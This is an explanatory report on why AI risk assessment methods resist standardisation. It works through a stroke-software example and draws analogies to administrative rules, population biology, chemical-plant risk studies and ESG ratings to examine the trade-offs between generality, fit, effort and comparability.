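# Why AI risk assessment methods are hard to standardise

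## What a risk assessment method contains

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have assessed risks for a long time, but the practice is new for AI. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul already call for risk assessments of the most advanced systems. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), they largely leave open how to carry one out.

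Regulators, companies and standards bodies would like a single procedure that works for any AI system. But a procedure that settles the hard judgements tends to fit only some systems, so one general enough for every system tends to leave those judgements to whoever carries it out. Examining the parts of a method helps explain why.

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act uses the same definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Management standards use a broader one. The vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints unchanged, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this includes the possibility that a product sells better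 than planned.

### The steps, and one example

Most methods follow the same sequence. The assessor sets the scope and the criteria, identifies the risks, estimates them, and judges whether they are acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this sequence to organise its review.

Software that helps doctors classify strokes can serve as an example. In most strokes, a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain, and a clot-dissolving drug can help if given within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. In the others, a blood vessel bursts, and the same drug would do harm. Doctors tell the two apart with a CT scan, and several companies sell software that analyses the scan and highlights what it finds. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) covers thirteen such products.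 It is guidance from NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices. NICE weighed clinical benefit and cost as well as safety, so the guidance is not strictly a risk assessment, but it contains most of the material for one.

Setting the scope means writing down what the system is for, who will use it and on whom. Here the system is meant to support a professional reading the scan, who may be a specialist neuroradiologist or an emergency doctor with much less practice. Half of UK stroke patients are about 77 or older, and scans of very old patients are often harder to interpret. The assessor also sets the criteria at this stage, such as the highest tolerable rate of missed bleeds, because someone who sets the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets.

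The next step is identification, which means looking for ways things could go wrong. The software could miss a bleed, and a doctor reassured by the result could give the drug. It could miss a clot, and a patient who needed treatment would go without. It could fail to process the scan while the time for treatment runs out. Clinical experts who advised NICE also worried that a doctor who had read the scan correctly could change their mind because the software disagreed. That last harm arises only when a doctor uses the software, so nobody will find it by studying the software alone.

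Estimation, which standards call risk analysis, assigns a likelihood and a severity to each harm. NICE found only one published study of the failure to process a scan. The software returned no result for 20 of 176 scans (11%), all of them perfusion scans, a type that helps doctors decide whether to remove a clot mechanically. Such a failure harms a patient only if the missing result delays treatment for long enough to matter. If, for illustration, one failure in twenty does so, then between five and six patients are harmed per thousand scans (0.11 × 0.05). If only one in two hundred does so, the figure drops to about one in two thousand. NICE gives no measurement of how often a failure leads to harm, so the estimate can change tenfold depending on the fraction assumed.

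The evidence on accuracy had a similar gap. NICE's reviewers found 15 accuracy studies in their first search, but all of them tested the software alone, although hospitals are supposed to use it alongside a clinician. The reviewers had to ask clinical experts to estimate how accurate a doctor using an average product would be for their economic model. The committee accepted this as reasonable when data are scarce, but noted that it is hard to estimate something that can't be observed directly.

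In the last step, risk evaluation, the assessor compares the estimates with the criteria. If a risk is too high, someone has to reduce it and the assessment starts again. NICE let hospitals use three of the products while researchers gather more evidence, on condition that a professional reviews every scan and that centres keep their existing reporting routines. It restricted the other ten to research. Its recommendations contain no maximum rate of missed bleeds, so the committee decided by judgement. By then, 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had some kind of AI decision support.

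### Assessment and its neighbours

Risk management includes risk assessment, as well as reducing, monitoring and reporting on risks. ISO's vocabulary defines risk assessment as identification, analysis and evaluation, and treats setting the scope and criteria as an earlier step. It makes sense to include that step in assessment, because assessors cannot reach a verdict without criteria.

An impact assessment covers more kinds of effect than a risk assessment. *AI assurance?* (2023), a review by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, defines an impact assessment as exploring how a system will affect people, for better or worse, and a risk assessment as looking at the likelihood of harmful outcomes. An audit is an outside examination of a system or the process around it, and can form part of either assessment. The Institute pointed out that people sometimes use these names interchangeably, so a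 document's title doesn't always show what its writers did.

The most damaging confusion is probably between assessment and testing. A test, or a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score), measures what a system can do under set conditions. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the results of capability tests on advanced models are useful inputs but cannot express risk on their own. The 15 stroke studies are an example, because a hospital could know the software's accuracy precisely and still not know how often its own patients would get the wrong drug.

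The Ada Lovelace Institute's review of published literature and draft laws found that, as of July 2023, there was no single standardised process for assessing the risks or impacts of AI, and no common vocabulary. Most methods shared five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the findings. Only the first two are assessment in the narrow sense, and the five do not include deciding how much risk is too much.

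Methods with the same components could still look very different. The Canadian government's mandatory tool was an online questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. The project team filled it in and the government published the result. A process the Institute designed for NHS imaging data brought in patients, doctors and nurses to help decide which risks mattered most. Microsoft's staff assessed the company's own products and did not publish the results.

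### Kinds of standard, and who does the work

A general (or horizontal) standard applies to AI systems in every sector. A sector (or vertical) standard applies to one industry or type of product, such as medical devices. Either can be a process standard, which prescribes steps and records but does not specify what result is acceptable. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, is a process standard for organisations of any size in any sector. A profile adapts a general framework to one sector, use or technology.

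Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The content of these standards attracts so much lobbying and argument because, for many companies, they will in practice serve as the law.

The AI Act also separates the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the stroke case, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. A good assessment needs both the company's knowledge of how it trained and tested the product and the hospital's knowledge of its own scanners, night shifts and patients. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models as able to perform a wide variety of tasks across different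 contexts. The provider of such a model may not know what it will be used for.

### The parts that a standard could fix

A standards committee can standardise some parts of a method and leave the rest alone. The table lists the parts roughly from the easiest to agree on to the hardest.

| Part | What everyone would share | In the stroke case |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of words such as "risk" and "hazard" | Whether "failure" includes a scan that the software cannot process |
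| Steps | The order of the work | Criteria before results |
| Records | What the assessor writes down and keeps | An entry for each harm, with its estimate and the person responsible |
| Lists of hazards | The sources of harm to check | Patient movement, streaks on the image, contrast dye that arrives poorly |
| Tests and metrics | What to measure, and how | Bleeds that doctors miss with the software and without it |
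| Rating scales | What earns a 1 and what earns a 5 | How bad a one-hour delay is |
| Weights | How much each kind of risk counts | A missed bleed against a leak of patient data |
| Acceptance thresholds | How much risk is too much | The highest tolerable rate of missed bleeds |

The degree of standardisation differs from row to row. The steps are close to standardised. The current (second) edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018, ISO confirmed it in 2023, and many later frameworks have a similar outline. Vocabulary is nearly as standardised, despite the two meanings of "risk". Standardising records is mostly a matter of adopting a form. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public bodies, includes a workbook for keeping records, though a department that already has a risk register may use that instead.

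There are many lists of hazards, which is itself a problem. The UK toolkit sorts its questions into nine categories, from financial risk to risks to people and the environment. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, has a great many entries, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes many of them as overlapping. Medical devices have separate guidance, *FprCEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, which includes example hazards for machine learning, according to its iTeh Standards page. A shared list helps assessors avoid overlooking hazards, but it can also lead them to believe that nothing is missing, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues report from earlier work on such lists.

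There is less agreement on tests and metrics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. Even the stroke studies, which come from a field with strong habits of measurement, did not use the same standard. Some checked the software against one clinician's reading and others against a panel's, so accuracy figures from different studies may not be comparable.

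Rating scales are easy to write, but it is hard to make a score mean the same thing in every setting. Under the UK toolkit, a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Any likelihood below 5% scores 1, whether it is one in twenty-five or one in a billion. On the impact scale, a delay of less than an hour in a citizen's access to a service is "negligible". That is sensible for a permit application, but for a stroke patient an hour is more than a fifth of the time in which the drug can be given. A competent team would score the injury to the patient instead, but it would have to rely on its own judgement, because the toolkit's numbered impact levels for service users include delays, complaints and costs but not injury.

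Assessors can use weights to combine several kinds of risk into one overall rating, a step called aggregation. The toolkit makes weights optional and lets the team choose their size. This flexibility is useful because some kinds of risk don't apply to every system. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts manufacturing defects, for which fairness between people is irrelevant, so any fixed weight on fairness above zero would distort the total.

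Acceptance thresholds are the hardest part, though some industries have them. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Each of these limits applies to one kind of machine and one kind of outcome. The term "AI system" covers stroke software, a tool that sorts job applications and a chatbot, and it is hard to see what single number could serve all three.

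The UK toolkit therefore lets each department set the limit. It offers sample levels of risk appetite from "averse" to "eager", and its guidance describes defining that appetite as the most challenging aspect of any such toolkit. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly argues that general standards cannot set performance thresholds that are meaningful across all sectors. It proposes adding profiles to address this. A profile for clinical decision support, for example, would keep the general method and add medicine's own metrics and limits.

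## Generalisability and practicability, and why they conflict

A method's generalisability is the range of AI systems, kinds of risk and settings it applies to without being rewritten. The UK toolkit generalises well, because a department can use the same workbook for a chatbot and a fraud detector. NICE's stroke evaluation generalises very little, since its cost model and accuracy studies would be useless for assessing a tool that sorts job applications and not much use for assessing software that reads chest X-rays.

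A method's generalisability is easy to overrate, because anyone can fill in a form about any system. The form is useful only if the answers bear on the risks that system poses. An instruction to list the dangers and think hard about them applies to every AI system, but it is too vague to count as a method.

A method is practicable if an assessor with ordinary time, data and skill can carry it out and get a result that settles a decision. A method can meet either of these requirements without meeting the other.

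### Cheap to run, or able to settle something

A fixed questionnaire is cheap to run. Canadian officials had to write the questions in their government's tool only once, and the hundredth team to answer them needs no more skill than the first. If practicability means low cost, it favours a single standard scheme, because each extra version requires more training and paperwork.

But a completed questionnaire may not make clear what to do next, and a method made for one use tends to be better for that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for assessing advanced models. The assessor writes a scenario, such as criminals using a language model to attack companies, breaks it down into quantities, and estimates the damage without AI. The assessor then chooses indicators, such as benchmark scores, and judges how far a given score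 would raise each quantity. Combining these gives statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage a year". A government or insurer with a limit in mind can act on such a statement. The six steps are fairly general, and Murray and colleagues also intend them for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But each of those risks needs its own scenarios and numbers, so much of the work has to be redone.

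*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) treats the two demands separately. It weighs an evaluation's informational value, or what people learn from it about the risk, against its burden, which includes computing, staff time and interference with the provider's business. The burden also depends on the provider, since a test that a large laboratory would hardly notice could occupy a small company for months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) prioritises validity and reliability over ease of measurement in rigorous assessment. This seems right when a system could kill someone, but excessive for low-risk systems such as one that suggests meeting times.

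A method can be measured on scope, fit and effort. Scope is its generalisability. Fit is how closely its result matches the risk in the setting where people use the system. Effort is the time, data and skill each assessment takes, excluding the work of writing the method. Many methods do well on two of these. A questionnaire has wide scope and takes little effort, but its fit may be poor. A team of specialists who study each system from scratch can have wide scope and good fit, but the effort is great. A test designed for one kind of product can fit well and take little effort, but only for that product. Can any method do well on all three?

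### The argument that it cannot

The case against rests on four claims:

1. The risk of a system depends on its context.
2. A procedure that determines a result must fix its metrics, weights and thresholds.
3. Any one fixed set of these misjudges some contexts.
4. Leaving them open costs expert work in each case and makes results harder to compare.

If all four are true, no procedure is at once universal, decisive, accurate and cheap.

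Hardly anyone disputes that risk depends on context, and a later section examines the evidence that fixed scores don't capture it. Mougan and colleagues give access conditions and platform integration as examples of what shapes a model's risk. A model behind a company's firewall is less exposed to hostile outsiders than the same model on a public website.

A verdict compares an estimated risk with a criterion, so it needs a metric to produce the estimate and a threshold to compare it with. If there are several kinds of risk, someone also has to decide how they combine, and even the rule "fail one, fail all" is a choice about weights. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit and publication of the result, but *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* points out that it sets no specific threshold. An employer can therefore meet the audit requirement by publishing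 an unfavourable audit.

A general standard can misjudge some contexts. Suppose it allows any detection system to miss at most 5% of cases, or fifty in a thousand cases a year. For an expenses office, where each miss is a false £20 claim, the total loss is £1,000, and a stricter limit could easily cost more than it saves. For a hospital detecting brain bleeds, fifty misses would be unacceptable, but lowering the limit to suit the hospital would put an unreasonable burden on the expenses office.

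The alternative is to let the assessor choose, and this takes skill. For fairness alone, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* counts more than 70 metrics, which define fairness differently and work under different conditions. An assessor has to pick among them, interpret the results and decide what to do when two of them give conflicting results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a workbook that guides assessors through identifying hazards, estimating risks and documenting their reasoning. The workbook saves time, but the assessor still has to do the reasoning. If two assessors choose different metrics, nobody can compare their results.

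Giving up any one of the four properties is enough to escape the conflict:

| Property given up | A method that gives it up | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A fixed questionnaire with a pass mark | It covers any system, costs little and gives a verdict |
| Low cost | Specialists who build a new risk model for every system | It covers any system, suits the setting and gives a verdict |
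| Universality | A blood-sugar limit of 140 mg/dL | It is accurate enough, costs little and gives a verdict |
| A verdict | "Use no system whose risks outweigh its benefits" | It covers any system, costs nothing and is hard to fault |

The last row looks like a joke, but a good deal of published AI policy is close to it.

### Comparable scores or relevant ones

David Piorkowski, Michael Hind and John Richards of IBM Research ran into the same conflict when they tried to work out what a numerical assessment of an AI model should look like. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, they compare the assessor to a home inspector, who judges a finished house without having watched anyone build it. They ask five things of a metric:

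- It should be reliable, giving the same value whoever does the measuring, as long as the system has not changed.
- It should be valid, measuring the thing the assessor cares about.
- It should be significant, so that a difference between two values means a real difference in risk.
- It should be applicable to different types of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network.
- It should be monotonic, so that when the model improves in the relevant respect, the score improves too.

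Readers should also be able to understand a score that summarises several metrics and see how each metric contributed to it. The score should be context-aware, meaning that a metric counts for more in uses where it matters more.

Context-awareness is hard to reconcile with a standard score. For example, a hypothetical text classifier scores 60 out of 100 for fairness and 90 for resistance to attack. A firm that uses it to sort job applications puts 80% of the weight on fairness and gets 66 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90). Another firm uses the same classifier to sort fault reports from machines, gives fairness no weight, and gets 90. Whether this violates reliability depends on whether "the system" means the classifier alone or the classifier in a particular use. Either way, a buyer who sees only the two scores would conclude that they belong to different products.

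Piorkowski, Hind and Richards want a consistent set of metrics with a clear rule for adding them up, so that people can compare two AI systems directly, as they compare home inspection reports. They also want to customise the assessment for each use. They say these goals seem to conflict, and note similar tensions in measuring business performance and health care. They do not say how scores built from different metrics could remain comparable.

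One option is to convert every harm into a common unit, such as money lost per year, which is roughly what Murray and colleagues do for cyber damage. This works well when the harms are all of one kind. But if one system loses money and another unfairly rejects job applicants, someone has to decide how many pounds an unfair rejection is worth. That exchange rate is itself a weight, and people will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about other weights.

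### Context as an input

The claim that any fixed set of metrics, weights and thresholds misjudges some contexts leaves a gap in the argument, because a fixed rule can specify different values for different contexts. US law, for example, caps a refrigerator's annual energy use at a level that varies with its capacity, yet every manufacturer follows the same rule. A universal procedure for AI could work like this on a larger scale. The assessor would describe the setting, look up the matching metrics and limits, and reach a decisive and accurate verdict. The procedure would also take little effort, since looking something up takes minutes.

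This objection logically defeats the argument, but its practical value depends on how large the table has to be. If ten attributes of context matter, such as who operates the system, whom it affects and how easily someone can undo its mistakes, and each has three possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different contexts. A committee that spent an hour on each would need about 35 years of full-time work, and an eleventh attribute would triple the total.

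But nobody would fill in such a table cell by cell, and most of the cells may be unnecessary. If only four of the ten attributes make a real difference, there are 81 contexts. If all ten matter but don't interact, each one raises or lowers the risk by the same amount whatever the others are, and the committee would need a starting value and two adjustments for each attribute, or 21 numbers. If attributes interact only in pairs, it would need 201 (the 21, plus four for each of the 45 pairs).

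Some attributes surely interact. Removing the human reviewer matters much more if the system recommends drug doses than if it recommends films, so no single adjustment for "no human review" would suit both. How common such cases are is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting attributes. One test would be to have experts assess a few hundred systems in full, each in its own setting, and then check how few attributes are enough to predict their verdicts. A few hundred cases could give decent estimates of 21 numbers, poor estimates of 201, and no useful estimate of most of the 59,049.

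The answer also determines whether the table is worth writing. Say that it saves 40 hours of expert work per assessment and that each entry takes an hour to settle. The full table would pay for itself after nearly 1,500 assessments, and the one with 201 numbers after about five. (This assumes that the verdicts from the table are as good as the experts', which is the point in dispute.)

Even a simple procedure can take a lot of work to apply honestly, because somebody also has to supply the inputs. For example, the question "Can a person step in before harm occurs?" may have three permitted answers, but finding the true one could mean spending several nights in a hospital watching what doctors do when the software's output conflicts with their judgement.

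### Diver's pilots and the disability grid

Lawyers have faced this problem for much longer than AI assessors. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver asked how precise a government agency's rules should be. He wanted rules to be transparent (everyone concerned understands the words in the same way), accessible (people can apply them without excessive effort) and congruent (they produce the outcomes their makers intended). In this report's terms, transparency is close to comparability, accessibility is low effort, and congruence is fit.

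His example was the retirement of airline pilots. One possible rule forbids anyone to fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. This rule is clear, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. Another rule forbids flying by anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. This describes the right pilots, but officials could disagree about what it means. The agency could instead publish tables covering every combination of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. These might be both objective and accurate, but they would be hard to use.

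Diver thought it was hopeless to try to escape with a fourth option. If the agency keeps the age limit but exempts pilots who are "reasonably healthy", the rule becomes vague again. Exempting those who can "press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear enough, but it has little to do with flying. Defining the exempt group accurately means going back to the tables.

US regulators adopted the age limit for pilots in 1959, though they conceded that the data did not support any particular age. More than twenty years later, an expert panel reviewed many medical and simulator tests and found none that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace the limit. Diver concluded, with some hesitation, that the rule should stay. Fixed limits do misjudge some contexts, but experts judging case by case also make mistakes, and if nobody knows how to measure what matters, tailoring may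 add cost without adding accuracy. In Diver's terms, a clearer rule can replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. For new kinds of AI risk, the evidence needed to tailor accurately is often missing too.

He also described a real rule that takes context as an input. The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to workers who become too disabled to work. Until 1978, officials weighed a claimant's age, education and experience case by case and relied heavily on the opinions of vocational experts. The agency then introduced a grid for many claims. The grid has four variables (physical capability, age, education and previous work), each with a handful of possible values, and each combination determines whether the claimant is considered disabled.

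The grid misclassified some claimants. It counted no one in their late forties who was unskilled, uneducated and able to do only sedentary work as disabled, and Diver doubted that this was right for all of them. He still defended the grid, mostly because of the number of claims and decision-makers. The programme received 1.23 million applications in 1981. Agencies in fifty states made the initial decisions, about 700 independent-minded judges heard the appeals, and studies had found that they decided inconsistently. Diver also thought that the errors clustered around borderline claimants, where a wrong decision does the least harm. The grid also left some room for judgement, since an official had to decide how much physical work the claimant could do before looking up the answer.

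He defended vague standards, however, for chartering national banks. The government received only about 120 applications a year, one central office decided them, and a new bank's chance of failing depended on local conditions that no table had captured. If he was right about both, the best degree of standardisation depends partly on the number of cases. Tools that sort job applications may be numerous and similar enough to justify a grid. The most advanced general-purpose models come from a few companies, so the case for studying each one separately is stronger.

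Diver sketched a way to measure his three qualities that would work just as well for AI risk methods. A sample of users would apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with each other measures transparency, how often they reach the answer the rule-maker wanted measures congruence, and the average time they take measures accessibility. He warned that these would be expensive proxies. A standards committee would still learn more from them than from another round of consultation on the draft wording.

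The analogy is limited because the disability grid covers one question about one kind of case, making it what AI standards would call a sector method. It shows that context can serve as an input within a field, but it doesn't show that one grid could cover pilots, banks and disability claims together, which is closer to what a universal AI procedure would have to do. A software company that knows the thresholds can also change its product, or just its description of the product, to end up on the right side of them, whereas pilots can't change their age.

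### Levins and the models that can't have everything

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) makes a similar argument about mathematical models of animal and plant populations. Modellers would like a model to be general (true of many populations), realistic (faithful to what affects them) and precise (able to give exact predictions). Levins reckoned that trying to get all three by including every factor could take a hundred simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and if they could, nobody would understand the answer. Biologists therefore had to give up some generality, realism or precision.

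- Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered to their own fish over a short period and got testable predictions for that case.
- Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote exact, general equations and hoped that the errors in their assumptions would cancel out.
- Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models covered many species realistically but predicted only directions and comparisons, such as whether an uncertain environment leads a species to use a wider range of habitats.

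The same choices appear in AI risk assessment. A method designed for one sector gives up generality, a fixed score for all systems gives up realism, and a framework that rates risk as "high", "medium" or "low" gives up precision.

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised the argument in 1993, and their objection is essentially the one about context as an input. They compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N. In the simpler one, dN/dt = rN, the population grows at a constant rate r per head. The other, dN/dt = rN + αN², adds a term for crowding. Setting α to zero turns the longer equation into the shorter one, so the longer one covers every case the shorter one does, and others. By their definitions it is more general, and where crowding has an effect it is also more realistic. Once a biologist fills in the numbers, it gives exact predictions too, so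 a modeller can apparently gain on one aim without losing on another.

*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) accepts the mathematics but denies that it describes what biologists do. Zero may be just another number in algebra, but a biologist who sets α to zero has to look for crowding, think about it and perhaps run an experiment to rule it out. A model that covers everything in this way ends up including predators that eat nothing and competitors that don't compete. Long risk forms similarly produce pages of "not applicable", and somebody has to check each item for those answers to be honest.

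He also clarified that a poor model can become more general, more realistic and more precise all at once, because it has so many flaws. These goals conflict only when a model is close to the best that anyone can currently build. From then on, improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. Many current AI risk assessment methods are far from that point. For example, splitting the UK toolkit's lowest likelihood category, which lumps together everything below 5%, would improve the fit with very little extra effort and no loss of scope. A committee that blames every defect of its method on an unavoidable trade-off could probably fix some of them.

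Later writers have mostly argued over what sort of claim Levins was making. Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, replies to Orzack and Sober that the thesis concerns the practice of building models as well as their formal properties. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, reads the 1966 paper as making the weaker claim that a model with all three virtues would be unmanageable rather than impossible. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) defend a more formal version of the thesis. They distinguish several kinds of trade-off and argue that some hold between how precisely a model specifies its parameters and how many systems it can cover.

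For AI risk assessment, the useful reading is that the conflict is practical. A universal procedure that accounts for every relevant feature of context may well be possible in principle, but an ordinary assessor would find it difficult to carry out by a deadline. That difficulty counts against the procedure's practicability, because the definition of practicability includes effort.

Levins also saw how the conflict might be reduced. Biologists cope with thousands of variables by using a few summary quantities, which he called sufficient parameters, that carry most of the information. A changeable climate, patchy habitat and scarce food all affect a species partly by making its environment more uncertain, so "uncertainty" can stand in for all of them. AI risk may have similar summary quantities, which would reduce the 59,049 contexts to a handful. But someone who knows only that an environment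 is uncertain can't tell why, and an assessor who knows only that a system scores badly for "exposure" doesn't know what to repair.

The comparison with biology fails because biologists and regulators use their results differently. A biologist can keep several imperfect models of one population and trust whatever they all agree on. A regulator can try several methods too, but must eventually allow or refuse the product, and someone may be hurt if the decision is wrong. Biologists can also check their models by counting the animals. Assessors of rare disasters seldom get to check their estimates, so a method with poor fit can stay in use for years without anyone noticing the problem.

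### Saving the expensive method for the hard cases

A rough estimate is enough when a system is far below or far above the acceptance threshold. This suggests using an easy general method for every system and a more demanding, tailored one only where the first leaves doubt. The disability programme worked this way, with simple tests for the obvious claims at both extremes and more refined criteria for the rest.

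Mougan and colleagues propose something similar for the model evaluations required under the EU's AI Act. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, which means, among other things, that regulators must choose the less burdensome of two equally effective options. Their example is the risk that an attacker uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the least burdensome of the three tests they compare, points the model to the segments of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack. If it succeeds, the assessor has learned little and moves on to BountyBench, which takes more effort to set up but is closer to the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run. None of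 the three makes the others redundant, because each is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness.

Screening first could save a lot of time. If a quick screen takes two hours, a full assessment takes a hundred, and the screen settles four cases out of five, the average falls from 100 hours to 22 (2 + 0.2 × 100). But this depends on most systems being easy to clear. A model that passes the simple hacking test still has to take the longer ones, so as models become more capable, the screen clears fewer of them and eventually adds more time than it saves.

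Like any universal procedure with fixed limits, the screen will misjudge some contexts. If it sends a harmless system for full assessment, the assessors lose a hundred hours but discover the mistake, whereas a dangerous system that it clears gets no further review. A committee designing such a screen would therefore do well to set cautious limits and pick some of the cleared systems at random for full assessment. Only these random checks could show, before someone gets hurt, how often the screen wrongly clears a system.

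## Comparability and the case for a single procedure

Two results are comparable if someone can learn something from the difference between them, whether they concern two systems or come from two assessors of the same system. Tailoring a method to each system can improve its fit, but it can also leave a regulator unable to tell, even from careful reports, which system to inspect first.

Without a common method, a system's rating depends partly on who rated it. A provider that can choose its method or its assessor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Learning from experience also becomes harder, because hospitals that define "failure" differently can't pool their records.

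A common method would help with all of this even if it were inaccurate. If every assessor overstates every risk tenfold, the riskiest system still ranks first, and a regulator who can inspect only five systems still picks the right five. This is probably the best argument for a single procedure. How much it matters depends on how far assessors disagree without one, and some of the best measurements of such disagreement come from outside AI.

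### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams in a European project called ASSURANCE analysed the risks of the same chemical plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator. They had the same documents, could question the plant's staff and agreed on some common assumptions, but each team used its own methods. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). All the teams found the most important hazards, but their risk estimates differed widely.

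| What the teams estimated | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a certain four-inch pipe breaks | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 1,400 years | 12 |
| How often the connection between a truck and its unloading arm fails | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| How far from a burst pressurised tank the gas could still kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
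| Radius of the zone where a resident's yearly risk of death from the plant exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| People affected by an accident expected once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

The radius matters because the Netherlands used that level of risk as its limit for people living near existing plants. A planner would have restricted building on about 5 hectares using the lowest estimate and about 540 using the highest. An owner free to choose between the two teams would have had reason to pick the one with the lower estimate.

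The estimates also show how a regulator could rank cases wrongly by comparing figures from different teams. Both teams thought the ship's unloading arm was more likely to fail than a certain large pipe, one by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of more than sixty. But one team put the arm's probability of failure at 1 in 100,000 per year, while the other put the pipe's at 9 in 100,000. A regulator who compared those two figures would conclude that the pipe was nine times as likely to fail as the arm.

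The teams' rankings of events were much more reliable than their numbers. Six teams estimated probabilities, and all six put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident, without considering how likely each one was, and put the same rupture among the most likely events. The agreement among the six supports the idea that a shared approach can rank risks correctly even when its numbers are poor, but the seventh team's result shows that the ranking can depend on which approach is chosen.

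Many of the causes were mundane. One team counted 10 metres of the pipeline that supplied the plant, and another counted 1,000. Some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was out of use, and others didn't. Teams took failure rates from different databases, or took different rates from the same one. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the definition of the scenarios and the assumptions behind them were probably the largest source of uncertainty. This is encouraging for standardisation, because a rule about how much pipe to count is short and fairly uncontroversial.

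The teams sometimes reached the same verdict despite their disagreement. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the Dutch limit was ten deaths. Every team that estimated this risk put the plant above the limit, partly because the organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences.

Nobody could say which team was right, because accidents like these are too rare at any one plant to measure how often they happen. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams, so anyone reading a single report would have thought the risk was better known than it was. Requiring all seven teams to use one method would have reduced the spread, but some of the uncertainty behind it would have remained and been harder to see.

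Assessors can check parts of such an analysis against measurements. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise in which 21 groups modelled how released ammonia spreads, using data from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Unlike comparing assessors' results with each other, comparing them with measurements can show that the assessors agree on a wrong answer.

### Where company ratings part ways

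Specialist agencies sell investors ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Like overall AI risk scores, these ratings combine many unlike things, such as carbon emissions and labour disputes, into one number. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies for 2014.

The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell exactly together. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across all six agencies, was 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Credit ratings, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99.

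Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, averaged each agency's indicators within each category, and used regression to recover the formula that each agency appeared to apply. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might include lobbying, for example, while another ignored it.
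- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one would look at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Weight accounted for 6%.

The exact shares depend on the categories used. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained everything, because the agencies had none in common. But a second set of categories, from an accounting standards body, gave results consistent with the first.

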